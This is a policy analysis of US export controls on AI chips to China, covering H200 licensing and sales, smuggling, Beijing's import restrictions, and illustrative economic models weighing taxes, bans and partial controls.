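Few H200s had reached China by the summer of 2026. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Kress said later that month that H200 sales to China had made up less than 1% of the previous quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue (ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026)).

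Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 to $37,500 per chip, that would be 64,000 to 80,000 H200s. This roughly fits AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia's figures imply less than $3.3 billion of licensed sales over the two quarters. Perhaps the sources overestimated the stock, or Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the chips as sales to China. Either way, the 600,000 shouldn't be counted as chips that China is using.

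Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, announced on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls that day, two days after BIS released its rule on foreign data centres. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as clearly more cautious about China.

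### Which buyers did Washington approve?

Some of the approvals raise doubts about how well officials screened the buyers. In July, officials reportedly cleared a unit of ZTE, the telecoms company the United States had cut off from American chips in 2018. Reuters had also reported that the Commerce Department was holding off on adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List, although officials had flagged them as security risks. They included DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. The administration reportedly wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

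An approval for ZTE doesn't show that the company misused or resold any chips. Kessler gave Congress a list of applications, but it is confidential, so outsiders can't check how officials decided. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

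Out-of-date lists would also undermine ITIF's plan, which would ban chip sales to companies on the Entity List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list in January 2025, so ITIF's rule would apparently have excluded Tencent, one of the first two companies to receive H200s.

Licensing should at least let the government know where the chips are. ITIF suggests that Chinese buyers could agree to location checks as a condition of their licences. Buyers of smuggled chips will not volunteer for these checks. ITIF opposes requiring them on all chips, partly because Beijing could use the requirement to claim that American chips contain backdoors.

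Washington has also weakened the incentive to buy legally. Representative Bill Huizenga complained that BIS guidance in May let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. If companies can keep those Blackwell chips, they have less reason to buy the weaker H200 legally.

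### Why does Beijing refuse chips its companies want?

Chinese regulators let companies bring some H200s into the mainland but wanted them to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside it. They permitted shipments to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong can't supply enough power to run them. Morrison Foerster notes that American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip can be delivered there as its American licence allows and still be unavailable to a data centre in Shenzhen.

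This policy has a rationale, even though Moonshot and other developers are short of computing power. If Chinese companies filled their data centres with H200s, Huawei, SMIC and CXMT would lose some of the future orders that justify building new factories. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that the approvals came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

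Rhodium Group anticipated much of this in July 2025, arguing that a sliding scale gives China another reason to support Huawei. The better Huawei's chips become, the more Washington has to relax its controls to keep Nvidia competitive, so China gains by developing its own chips even if it plans to keep buying American ones. Nvidia's unexplained halt in November gave buyers another reason to want a domestic supplier.

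Chinese developers depend on CUDA, but that may not last. Huawei has reportedly been working on software that would let CUDA-based models run on its Ascend chips. It took a similar approach with phones. It kept its operating system compatible with Android apps while developers built versions for Huawei's own system, then released one that didn't need Android. Rhodium Group thinks repeating this with AI chips would be difficult, but Chinese developers have a strong shared interest in helping.

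Beijing can limit Nvidia's sales to fewer chips than Washington allows, and it had tools for doing so even before the H20 dispute. Energy-efficiency rules from 2024 bar new installations of the H20, though officials may not enforce them.

### Is a taxed legal market better than prohibition?

*The Market for Illegal Goods: The Case of Drugs* (Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman, 2006) argues that taxing a legal product can reduce consumption more than banning it, even if the ban is enforced as well as the government can afford. Under a ban, sellers charge more to cover the costs of hiding and the risk of punishment, and the government pays for police. A tax also raises the price, but the government collects the increase as revenue. Some sellers will go underground to avoid the tax, but the government can still punish them.

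The result of a ban depends heavily on how buyers respond to price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is a constant *e* and the price rises by a factor of *k*, the quantity changes by a factor of *k*^*e* and total spending by a factor of *k* × *k*^*e*. For a 50% price rise and an elasticity of −0.5:

Quantity: 1.5^(−0.5) ≈ 0.82

Spending: 1.5 × 0.82 ≈ 1.22

When the price rises 50%, buyers get about 18% fewer chips but spend about 22% more. Suppose they would have bought 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, or $4 billion in total. At $60,000, they buy about 82,000 for $4.9 billion. The extra $20,000 per chip totals $1.6 billion, which covers the smugglers' costs and profits under a ban and goes to the government under a tax.

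If demand is more sensitive to price, enforcement shrinks the black market's revenue as well as its volume:

| Elasticity | Change in quantity | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −18% | +22% |
| −1 | −33% | 0% |
| −2 | −56% | −33% |

A company that spends a fixed budget on chips whatever their price has a price elasticity of demand of −1. A weapons laboratory that needs only a few chips is probably much less sensitive to price. Nobody has reliably measured the elasticity for smuggled AI chips, so it isn't clear whether tighter enforcement would make smugglers richer or poorer.

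The comparison with drugs has limits. A tax applies equally to a weapons laboratory and a shopping website, so licensing officers still have to screen buyers. Becker and colleagues also compared legal and illegal versions of the same product, but smugglers in China often sell better chips than the licensed ones.

On price alone, a taxed H200 might not undercut a smuggled Blackwell. If a server with eight H200s costs $300,000 and Nvidia passes the full 25% tariff on to the buyer, each H100-equivalent costs about $46,900. At the prices in the Supermicro case, smuggled Blackwell servers would cost about $35,400 per H100-equivalent even after a 100% markup, because the newer chips provide more computing power for the money. These are rough numbers, and a legal buyer also gets a warranty and avoids the risk of fraud.

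Chinese H200 prices in late 2026 don't suggest that legal sales had undercut the black market. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a mainland seller was asking about three times as much for an eight-chip H200 server as a year earlier, and that a university bought two H200s for 437,350 yuan (about $65,600) each. One quotation and one purchase are weak evidence, and rising memory costs may explain part of the increase. Beijing also let in too few legal chips to affect prices much.

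### Do legal chips replace other chips or add to them?

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, former National Security Council official David Feith and analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations argue that China will take every chip it can get, so legal chips add to the smuggled and domestic ones instead of replacing them. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

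The effect of each licensed chip on China's total computing power is:

Net addition = 1 − smuggled chips displaced − domestic chips displaced

Measured by computing power, an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. If each licensed H200 displaces 0.3 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips and 0.1 of domestic ones, China gains 0.6. Licensing would reduce China's total computing power in the short run only if each legal chip displaced more computing power than it added, which is hard to imagine while Chinese companies are short of chips.

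Epoch's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 was 480,000 H100-equivalents. If China bought its full allowance of a million H200s in a year and smuggling on that scale stopped completely, it would still have a net gain of 520,000 H100-equivalents. Domestic production would probably fall very little, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Chris McGuire estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

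Even a chip as weak as the H20 can help Chinese companies serve more users, the task where their shortage of computing power is most obvious. Rhodium Group warned that H20 sales could help Beijing spread AI through factories and logistics, where China is already strong.

Supporters of licensing can accept all of this and still argue that Washington would gain in the long run. If legal sales took enough revenue and guaranteed orders from Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, those companies would build fewer factories, and China might have fewer chips in the 2030s than under a ban. This would require Chinese companies to buy American chips in very large numbers for years, but Beijing has been limiting imports to protect its own chipmakers.

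## Can controls hold back military AI while leaving the ordinary economy room to grow?

Controls can probably do this in part. Governments can restrict the very large clusters of chips that train leading AI models, which hospitals and most factories don't need. They can also ask data centres outside China who is using their chips and, with more difficulty, what for. Once chips are inside China, foreign governments have no reliable way to keep them in civilian hands.

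### A small yard with a high fence

In 2022, President Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan described American technology policy as a "small yard, high fence". The government would tightly restrict the few technologies that mattered most for security and leave other trade alone. In Cold War terms, this is a strategic embargo rather than economic warfare.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a similar aim for AI in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He wrote that the purpose of the controls was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that China should still enjoy AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life. Amodei wants stricter chip controls than Washington has, which is compatible with sharing those benefits if they can reach people without the chips. For example, a Chinese patient can take a drug that an American laboratory discovered with AI.

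Amodei's offer seems to come with conditions. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that democracies first secure a lead in AI and then share its benefits with countries that support them, until their rivals would be better off accepting the same bargain than competing. The consultant Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, describes this position as support for using an AI lead to force regime change in China. That is harsher than what Amodei wrote, but Chinese leaders might not see much difference. Offering AI models in China would be one obvious way to share the benefits, but for now Amodei's own company doesn't do so, and in September 2025 it also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership.

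The "small yard" of controlled technologies has also turned out to be larger than its name suggests. Triolo points out that American officials' security concerns included biotechnology and green technology as well as chips and quantum computing. The October 2022 controls on chip factories began at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations, although leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. A factory that made ordinary processors could therefore lose access to American machines.

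European lists have grown too. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) found that the product categories the European Union flags as dual-use (having both civilian and military uses) covered 25% of world trade in 2007 and 45% in 2023. Additions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine included air conditioners and refrigerators. Most goods in these categories are harmless, and flagging them only prompts customs officers to look more closely. But if such a list can grow to include refrigerators, governments that promise to restrict only a few critical technologies need some mechanism to hold them to it.

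### Why leave room?

Supporters of narrow controls appeal partly to fairness. Most Chinese people have no say in what their army does, and a shortage of computing power can deprive them of better medical care or higher wages. The argument is strongest for uses such as reading hospital scans, where a little computing power can help many patients. But a government that expects AI to decide a war could reasonably accept some harm to Chinese consumers to avoid losing it.

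Narrow controls may also give Beijing less reason to retaliate. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. On 4 April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets. Triolo writes that every American missile guidance system contains such magnets, so China can respond to controls aimed at its military by restricting supplies that the American military needs.

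Beijing's April licensing measure came two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, which are a more obvious trigger than the chip controls, which Triolo presents as the cause. Beijing's great expansion of the licensing on 9 October 2025 is better evidence for Triolo's view, because it came ten days after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. The two governments then suspended both measures, which suggests that Beijing was at least partly reacting to the scope of American controls.

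However, exempting some civilian uses may not prevent retaliation. BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres exempted the systems that online shops use to recommend products, but China's Commerce Ministry still warned of countermeasures within days, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Could cutting off trade make war more likely?

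The most serious argument for leaving the ordinary economy room to grow is that a country may fight if it expects to lose trade it depends on. The political scientist Dale Copeland developed this idea in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberal theorists say trade prevents war because fighting would interrupt it, while realists say dependence on foreign goods makes a country feel vulnerable, which can lead it to seize what it needs. Copeland argues that either can happen, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue.

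Suppose trade is worth 10 to a country each year, and losing it would cost 40 because factories would close. If leaders think trade will continue with probability *p*, its expected value is:

10 × *p* − 40 × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 95%, the value is 7.5. When *p* is 60%, the value is −10, even though the country is trading as much as before. If the same leaders think a war would leave them at −5, they will prefer peace when *p* is above 70% and war when it is below.

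Japan in 1941 is Copeland's best-known case. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940, then froze Japanese assets in July 1941, which in practice ended oil sales. The Japanese navy had enough oil for roughly two years, so each month of waiting would leave it weaker. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

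Critics reply that this account starts too late. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937, and the asset freeze was a response to its move into southern Indochina. The political scientist Jack Snyder puts more weight on Japanese politics. The army and navy supported each other's plans for expansion, he argues, until the country was overextended. Copeland answers that fear of losing markets and raw materials also drove the earlier expansion, because other powers had raised trade barriers during the Depression. This is hard to settle from the records, since leaders who have already chosen war have good reason to say they had no alternative.

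Even if Copeland is right about Japan, the comparison between oil and AI chips is weak. A navy has to keep replacing the fuel it burns, but a chip works for years, and Chinese companies already supply about half of China's AI chip market. Japan could also hope to pump oil from captured wells, but an army that captured TSMC's factories would need foreign engineers and spare parts to run them, and might find them wrecked.

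Denying China chips could still weaken one reason for peace. If Chinese companies can buy Taiwan's best chips, they would lose that supply in a war over Taiwan, but if controls have already cut them off, they have less to lose. Access to chips seems a minor reason for peace compared with the rest of China's trade, which a war would also put at risk. Under Copeland's theory, restrictions that keep spreading are more worrying, because Chinese leaders might then expect to lose that other trade too. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead and Washington's reversals on the H20 have probably made American intentions harder to predict.

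Leaving room for the civilian economy wouldn't remove every motive for war. If Chinese leaders believed that AI would soon give the United States a decisive military advantage, they might want to act before that happened, even if Chinese hospitals had all the chips they needed. A policy meant to prevent Chinese military dominance could create this fear if it seemed likely to produce American dominance instead.

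### Weighing military harm against economic cost

Alekseev and Lin, economists at Harvard Business School, worked out how heavily a country should tax exports that both a rival's army and its civilians use. A ban is equivalent to a tax so high that nobody buys. In their illustration for chips, about 20 cents of each dollar of American sales to China goes to the Chinese military, directly or through other products, and about 10 cents returns to the United States inside imported electronics.

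If sales are $10 billion, the military's share is $2 billion, and $1 billion's worth comes back to American buyers in electronics. A tax that raises the price by 10% adds $200 million to the military's chip costs, or about 0.07% of a $300 billion defence budget. In the simplest version of the model, security depends on the ratio between the two armed forces, so raising the rival's military costs by 1% is worth 1% of one's own defence budget. With an American defence budget of $900 billion, the gain is about $600 million. American electronics buyers pay $100 million more, which leaves a net benefit of about $500 million before counting the sales that the tax prevents.

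Including those lost sales gives a formula for the best tax. Without import tariffs, and without the extra tax that a dominant seller could charge simply to make money, it is:

(*τ* − 1) / *τ* = (*ω* × *m* − *d*) / *σ*

*τ* is the price with the tax divided by the price without it. *m*, called "military centrality", is the share of sales that ends up with the foreign military. *d*, called "distortion centrality", is in this case the share that returns as imports. *ω* is the exporter's military spending divided by its rival's. *σ* measures how readily buyers turn to other suppliers. If *σ* is 2, a 1% price rise reduces purchases by about 2%.

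With *m* = 0.2, *d* = 0.1, *ω* = 3 and *σ* = 2, the right-hand side is 0.25, so *τ* is 1.33 and the best tax is 33%. If Chinese buyers could switch to Huawei more easily, so that *σ* were 5, the best tax would fall to 11%. By this reasoning, a government should relax its chip controls as Chinese chips improve, which is also what a sliding scale would do.

The answer depends heavily on how much the military uses. These are the best taxes when *d* is 0.1 and *σ* is 2:

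| Share reaching the military | *ω* = 1 | *ω* = 3 | *ω* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% subsidy | 2% subsidy | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 33% | 122% |
| 50% | 25% | 233% | Ban |

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the military share of China's AI chips. The 20% in the illustration may be far too high for chips that mostly run shopping apps and chatbots. But the model gives the same weight to every dollar of military purchases, whether the chips run a payroll or design a warhead, so it could understate the harm from a small number of dangerous uses.

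The *d* in the formula represents costs to the exporter's own economy. The model gives no weight to losses for Chinese patients and workers, so it leaves out the fairness argument, but it could be extended to include it. If the other 70 cents of each dollar benefits Chinese civilians, and Washington values each dollar they lose at 10 cents, the numerator falls by another 0.07 and the tax drops from 33% to 27%. At 50 cents per dollar lost, the tax would be only 8%.

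The model also takes the probability of war as given. If Copeland is right that restrictions can make war more likely, its formula sets the tax too high. In a larger version of the model, shipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. A government that can't stop smuggling therefore gets less security for the same harm to civilians.

### Can a limit on power or quantity separate civilians from soldiers?

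Few tasks divide neatly into civilian work that needs weak chips and military work that needs strong ones, so a performance limit can't cleanly separate the two. Software that finds tumours in scans resembles software that finds tanks in satellite pictures, and both can run on modest chips. A limit on each chip mainly makes it more expensive to train the largest models, because developers need more chips and more electricity. It therefore suits people like Amodei, who worry mainly about the most capable models, better than people who worry about drones.

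Limiting the total number of chips is likely to hurt civilians first. Suppose China has 2 million AI chips and its military needs 20,000, or 1%. If controls cut the total to 1 million and the military gets its chips first, civilians lose just over half of theirs and the military loses none. A national quota would constrain the military only if it needed a very large number of chips.

Outside China, officials can limit how many chips Chinese companies rent at each site. BIS does this by requiring a licence above about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. At that rate, 760 chips could train V3 in about five months. The newest models need far more computing power than V3 did, so the limit mainly holds back the most ambitious developers.

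### The exemption for recommender systems

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also tries to divide users by what they do. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", "such as those used by online retailers and social media companies", because the agency says they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. The agency fears that, without the rule, customers could use large rentals to train or run models that help with weapons design, cyberattacks or disinformation.

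Controlling the use of rented chips is a major change for BIS, which had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency now requires sellers to consider how a data centre will use their chips, and the exemption for recommender systems makes sense only if someone can tell them from other AI.

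A recommender estimates how likely a person is to click on, watch or buy each of many items, then ranks them accordingly. A traditional recommender stores a list of numbers for each user and each item, then looks up the relevant lists and combines them. This takes a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic, and the workload rises and falls with the number of people online. Training a language model, by contrast, keeps thousands of chips multiplying almost constantly for weeks. An auditor who could see each chip's activity would have a reasonable chance of telling the two apart.

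The difference between recommenders and language models is shrinking, though. In 2024, researchers at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), built much like a language model. A retailer could also train a general language model and use it to recommend shoes, but the same model might also write computer code. A definition based on purpose would let this model through, whereas one based on the older technology would exclude some real recommenders.

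Even a clear definition would leave room for cheating. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 5,000 H100s for recommendations and secretly uses 20% of their time to train something else. That equals full-time use of 1,000 chips, which is above the licensing threshold and could complete the V3 training run in about four months. The cheating might be easiest at night, when fewer customers are shopping and an inspector is unlikely to visit.

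A workable check would probably combine several measures. The data-centre operator could run exempt work on separate machines, much as Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider separating Chinese customers' computing power from everyone else's. It could continuously record the chips' power use, memory activity and network traffic, and an outside auditor could pick hours at random and ask to see the program that was running. The operator could also forbid the customer to take the finished model away, since a recommender for shoppers in Southeast Asia can run in the data centre that trained it. That would have stopped engineers like those who flew to Malaysia with hard drives and planned to bring their models home.

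Customers would object to strangers examining their code, and operators have little commercial reason to look hard at a large tenant. Avellar and Grunewald's low rating for checks on a tenant's line of business suggests that those wouldn't help much either. BIS also has few people to check the auditors. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the agency that has to apply the exemption wasn't its main author. Officials can still improve the wording, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

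The claim that recommenders are harmless is debatable. Social media companies use them to decide what millions of people see, and the same rule lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats it is meant to prevent. In 2024, Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's American business, partly because lawmakers feared that Beijing could use the app's recommendation algorithm to influence Americans. But most of the computing power used for recommenders probably goes towards advertising and sales, and a state could spread propaganda through existing apps without much more computing power.

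The exemption also protects different activities from the ones Amodei mentioned. It covers shopping and social media but doesn't mention medicine or science. If a Chinese drug company wanted to rent several thousand chips abroad, its supplier would apparently need a licence, because the same computing power could train a model useful for biological weapons. Most hospitals would never reach the threshold of 760 H100s, so the threshold probably protects them more than any exemption by use would. Large Chinese internet companies and the foreign data centres that serve them are likely to benefit most from the exemption.

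A supplier of AI services could control their use more closely than a supplier of chips could. If a Chinese hospital sent its scans to a model in Singapore, the company running the model could see each request and refuse suspicious ones. The hospital would get the benefit without controlling the chips or the model. But Beijing might not allow sensitive medical data to leave the country, and a dishonest customer could use the answers to train its own model.

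### Does military-civil fusion erase the line?

Governments can also restrict named users. In late November 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, and said it would review their licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). Yet Washington had approved Alibaba to buy H200s earlier that year. Officials can justify treating parts of one company differently if they can stop chips from moving between them, but they have little means of doing that in China.

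The strongest objection to this approach is that China deliberately blurs the line between its military and civilian sectors. Its policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, encourages the armed forces to use civilian technology and private companies to work on defence projects. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. On this view, the army can get access to a chip sold to Alibaba whenever it wants, so exempting civilian buyers does little to keep chips from the military.

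Triolo replies that the policy is vague and that every modern military uses civilian technology. American AI companies, for instance, work openly with the Pentagon. He also says there is no evidence that DeepSeek directly supports the Chinese government, or that any military has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. But a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, though the official didn't publish proof. Washington has also wavered in its judgements about companies. The Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as companies with military links, then withdrew an updated list in February 2026 under pressure from the White House.

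Both sides have a point, because Triolo is mostly describing the share of chips the Chinese military uses now, while the objection concerns the share it could take in a crisis. In Alekseev and Lin's formula, with American military spending at three times China's, a military share of 2% justifies no tax, but a share of 50% justifies a tax of 233%. A planner who expects Beijing to requisition data centres during a war over Taiwan should use a share closer to 50%, even if nearly all the chips serve civilian purposes today.

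China's army can take over servers in Shenzhen but not in Malaysia, where the operator could cut off Chinese tenants if a war began. Renting Chinese businesses chips located abroad therefore gives them room to grow at less military risk than selling them the same chips, provided the operator prevents customers from training dangerous models and taking them home. American policy doesn't clearly reflect this difference, since officials judge both the larger foreign rentals and H200 sales to China case by case.

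## Why might policy settle on a partly porous regime?

Some people defend a partly porous regime as the best policy, arguing that blocking every chip would eventually leave China with more computing power than a looser limit would. Others expect policy to end up partly porous whether or not that is best, because of what chip companies, allied governments, American officials and Beijing want. Partial control is the best policy only if Chinese industry responds to controls in a particular way and trusts Washington to keep its limits where they are. The second claim has better support, although American policy has so far moved back and forth within a range instead of settling at one level.

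### When would partial control beat total denial?

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the argument for partial control has to assume. Let *t* be the tightness of the controls, from 0 for free trade to 1 for a complete ban on legal sales of advanced chips. China's computing power in year *n* is:

100(1 − *t*) + 30*t*² + 20 + 8*n* × *t*²

As the controls tighten, legal imports fall from 100 to zero and smuggling grows from zero to 30. Chinese factories supply 20 regardless of the controls, plus an amount that rises every year, and faster under tighter controls. Smuggling and this extra production both depend on the square of *t*, the tightness of the controls, so mild controls cause little of either, and each further step adds more than the one before.

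| Tightness | Legal imports | Smuggled | Domestic, year 2 | Total, year 2 | Domestic, year 5 | Total, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 8 | 24 | 82 | 30 | 88 |
| 0.71 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 72 | 40 | 84 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 36 | 66 | 60 | 90 |

In year 2, total denial is best for Washington because it leaves China with only 66. By year 5, Chinese factories have grown enough that the best tightness is about 0.71, which leaves China with 84, against 90 under total denial and 120 under free trade. Total denial would therefore leave China with 6 more than the best policy would, far less than the extra 36 China would have with no controls.

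Collecting the terms gives 120 − 100*t* + (30 + 8*n*)*t*², which is lowest when:

*t* = 50 / (30 + 8*n*)

This equals 1 when *n* is 2.5, so total denial is best for the first two and a half years and too strict after that. From year 9, total denial leaves China with more computing power than free trade would.

This result depends on the assumption that smuggling and extra domestic output rise with the square of *t*. If they instead rise in proportion to *t*, China's computing power in year 5 is 120 − 30*t*, so every bit of tightening helps and total denial again leaves China with the least. Total denial still leaves China with 90, because it provokes as much smuggling and production as before, but a tightness of 0.71 now leaves it with 99 instead of 84. Showing that controls encourage smuggling and self-reliance is therefore not enough to make the case for partial control. Its supporters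 also need to show that the last steps of tightening provoke much more of both than the first steps do.

There is little evidence for this, and some evidence against it. The memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers before significant American controls applied to it, which suggests that part of the response comes early. If mild controls provoke nearly the full response, an intermediate level could be the worst choice. Smugglers reportedly sold more after the H20 ban, as the squared version predicts, but the ban may not have been the cause. The measured innovation responses to the 2007 controls don't settle the question either, because they compare controlled products with uncontrolled ones and don't cover levels in between.

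Washington may also care about more than limiting China's total computing power. If it values the benefit of each unit sold legally at a fifth of the harm the unit does, perhaps because the revenue helps American companies, the best tightness in year 2 falls from 1 to 0.87. The cost of catching the last few smugglers also favours a tightness below 1. Concern about weapons laboratories favours tighter controls, but the model leaves this out because it treats a chip used to design missiles the same as one used to run a shopping app.

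### How soon will computing power matter most?

People who expect AI to transform warfare or automate AI research within a few years have good reason to prefer tighter controls. They care about how much computing power China has when that happens, so they should choose the policy that is best in year 2 of the model.

Someone unsure when the decisive moment will come can put the expected number of years into the formula for the best tightness. A 90% chance of year 2 and a 10% chance of year 5 gives an average of 2.3 years, so total denial is still best. With equal chances, the average is 3.5 years and the best tightness is 0.86. If the expected wait is ten years, the best tightness falls to 0.45. People who agree about smuggling and Chinese factories can therefore still disagree about policy because they have different expectations about AI.

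The two mistakes are about equally bad in this model. If Washington chooses 0.71 and the decisive moment comes in year 2, China has 72 instead of 66. If Washington chooses total denial and the moment comes in year 5, China has 90 instead of 84. But someone who thinks a country could fall behind permanently in year 2 would consider the first mistake much worse, because a government that loses a slower race can still change course.

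A government that begins with total denial has a reason to continue it, though, even if a milder policy would have been better from the start. After five years of total denial, Chinese factories in the model produce 60, and those factories would remain under a looser policy. Loosening the controls to a tightness of 0.71 would then add 29 in legal imports and remove only 15 in smuggling, leaving China with 104.

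### Why might a dominant power promise restraint?

Research on economic coercion offers a more general argument for partial control. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a "hegemon", a country that can threaten to withhold something others need. Other governments first decide how much to support their own alternatives. The hegemon then demands money or political concessions, and each foreign company decides whether to comply or lose access.

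A company complies only if:

*V* − *T* ≥ *V*°

*V* is what the company earns with the hegemon's product, *V*° is what it earns without it, and *T* is the cost of the hegemon's demands. The largest *T* the hegemon can impose is therefore *V* − *V*°, which measures its power.

Suppose a Chinese company earns 100 with American chips and 60 with Chinese ones. Washington can demand up to 40, which leaves the company with 60, however good the American chips are. Beijing therefore has a strong incentive to raise what the company can earn with Chinese chips. If it keeps American chips out, and the extra customers help Chinese chipmakers improve until the company earns 75, the company is better off and Washington can no longer extract the 40. In the simplest version of the paper's model, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon like this, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had used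 coercion.

If Washington could instead promise never to take more than 10% of *V*, the company would keep 90. Beijing would prefer 90 to 75, and Washington would get 10 instead of nothing. A hegemon can therefore gain by limiting its own power. Clayton and colleagues see international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly as ways for powerful countries to make such promises.

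They also show that this power falls quickly once buyers have even a small alternative. They measure it from the hegemon's share of spending on a product and from how easily buyers can switch. In the standard formula for this kind of market, losing a supplier with a share *s* of spending multiplies a buyer's costs by:

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(*ε* − 1))

*ε* measures how easily one supplier's product replaces another's. If *ε* is 3, the results are:

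| Supplier's share | Buyer's costs after losing the supplier |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10 times as high |
| 95% | 4.5 times as high |
| 85% | 2.6 times as high |
| 50% | 1.4 times as high |
| 34% | 1.2 times as high |

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95% before the controls to 34% in the first half of 2026. These are shares of chips sold rather than of spending, and *ε* is a guess, but the loss of leverage is probably large. The loss is smaller for training leading models, where Chinese chips are poor replacements for Nvidia's. ASML is still the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

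Lost customers may also stay away after the controls end. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) draws on a 2019 dispute in which Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials that South Korea bought almost entirely from Japanese companies. Korean chipmakers found new suppliers. In Park's model, a cut-off customer pays to help a weaker supplier improve, and then returns to the old supplier only for a much better price. This happens only if another supplier is good enough to be worth helping. Such suppliers existed for chipmaking materials, and Huawei is one for AI chips, but ASML has no comparable rival yet.

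The theory of coercion fits chip controls imperfectly. Clayton and colleagues apply it mainly to financial services, and their hegemon wants concessions from companies that keep buying. The chip controls are meant to keep computing power away from China, so every chip sold because of Washington's restraint works against that purpose. Restraint makes sense only if the benefit of keeping China dependent outweighs the harm from the computing power China gains. The theory better describes some of the Trump administration's decisions, such as taking a share of H20 and H200 sales and using the H20 in talks about minerals.

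### Could Washington make such a promise credible?

In the model with invented numbers, partial control works only if China believes it will last. Suppose Washington announces a tightness of 0.71. Chinese companies can build factories for that level, or they can assume that Washington will eventually deny them everything. China's computing power in year 5 depends on what they prepared for and on what Washington then does:

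| China prepares for | Washington keeps to 0.71 | Washington denies everything |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness of 0.71 | 84 | 70 |
| Total denial | 104 | 90 |

Whatever China has prepared for, Washington does better by denying everything when year 5 arrives. If Chinese companies trusted the promise, breaking it would reduce China's computing power from 84 to 70. Chinese planners can work this out in advance, so they have good reason to prepare for total denial. If Washington then kept its promise anyway, China would have 104, more than if Washington had never tried to be moderate. (The table leaves out chips that China imported in earlier years, which would soften a sudden cut-off.)

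Washington's record gives Chinese buyers little reason to trust it. It banned the H20, reversed the ban within months and later described the ban as a negotiating tactic. Even a trade that looks legal may carry risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Allied companies face uncertainty too. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips in China, lost their standing permission to receive American tools there and now depend on annual licences.

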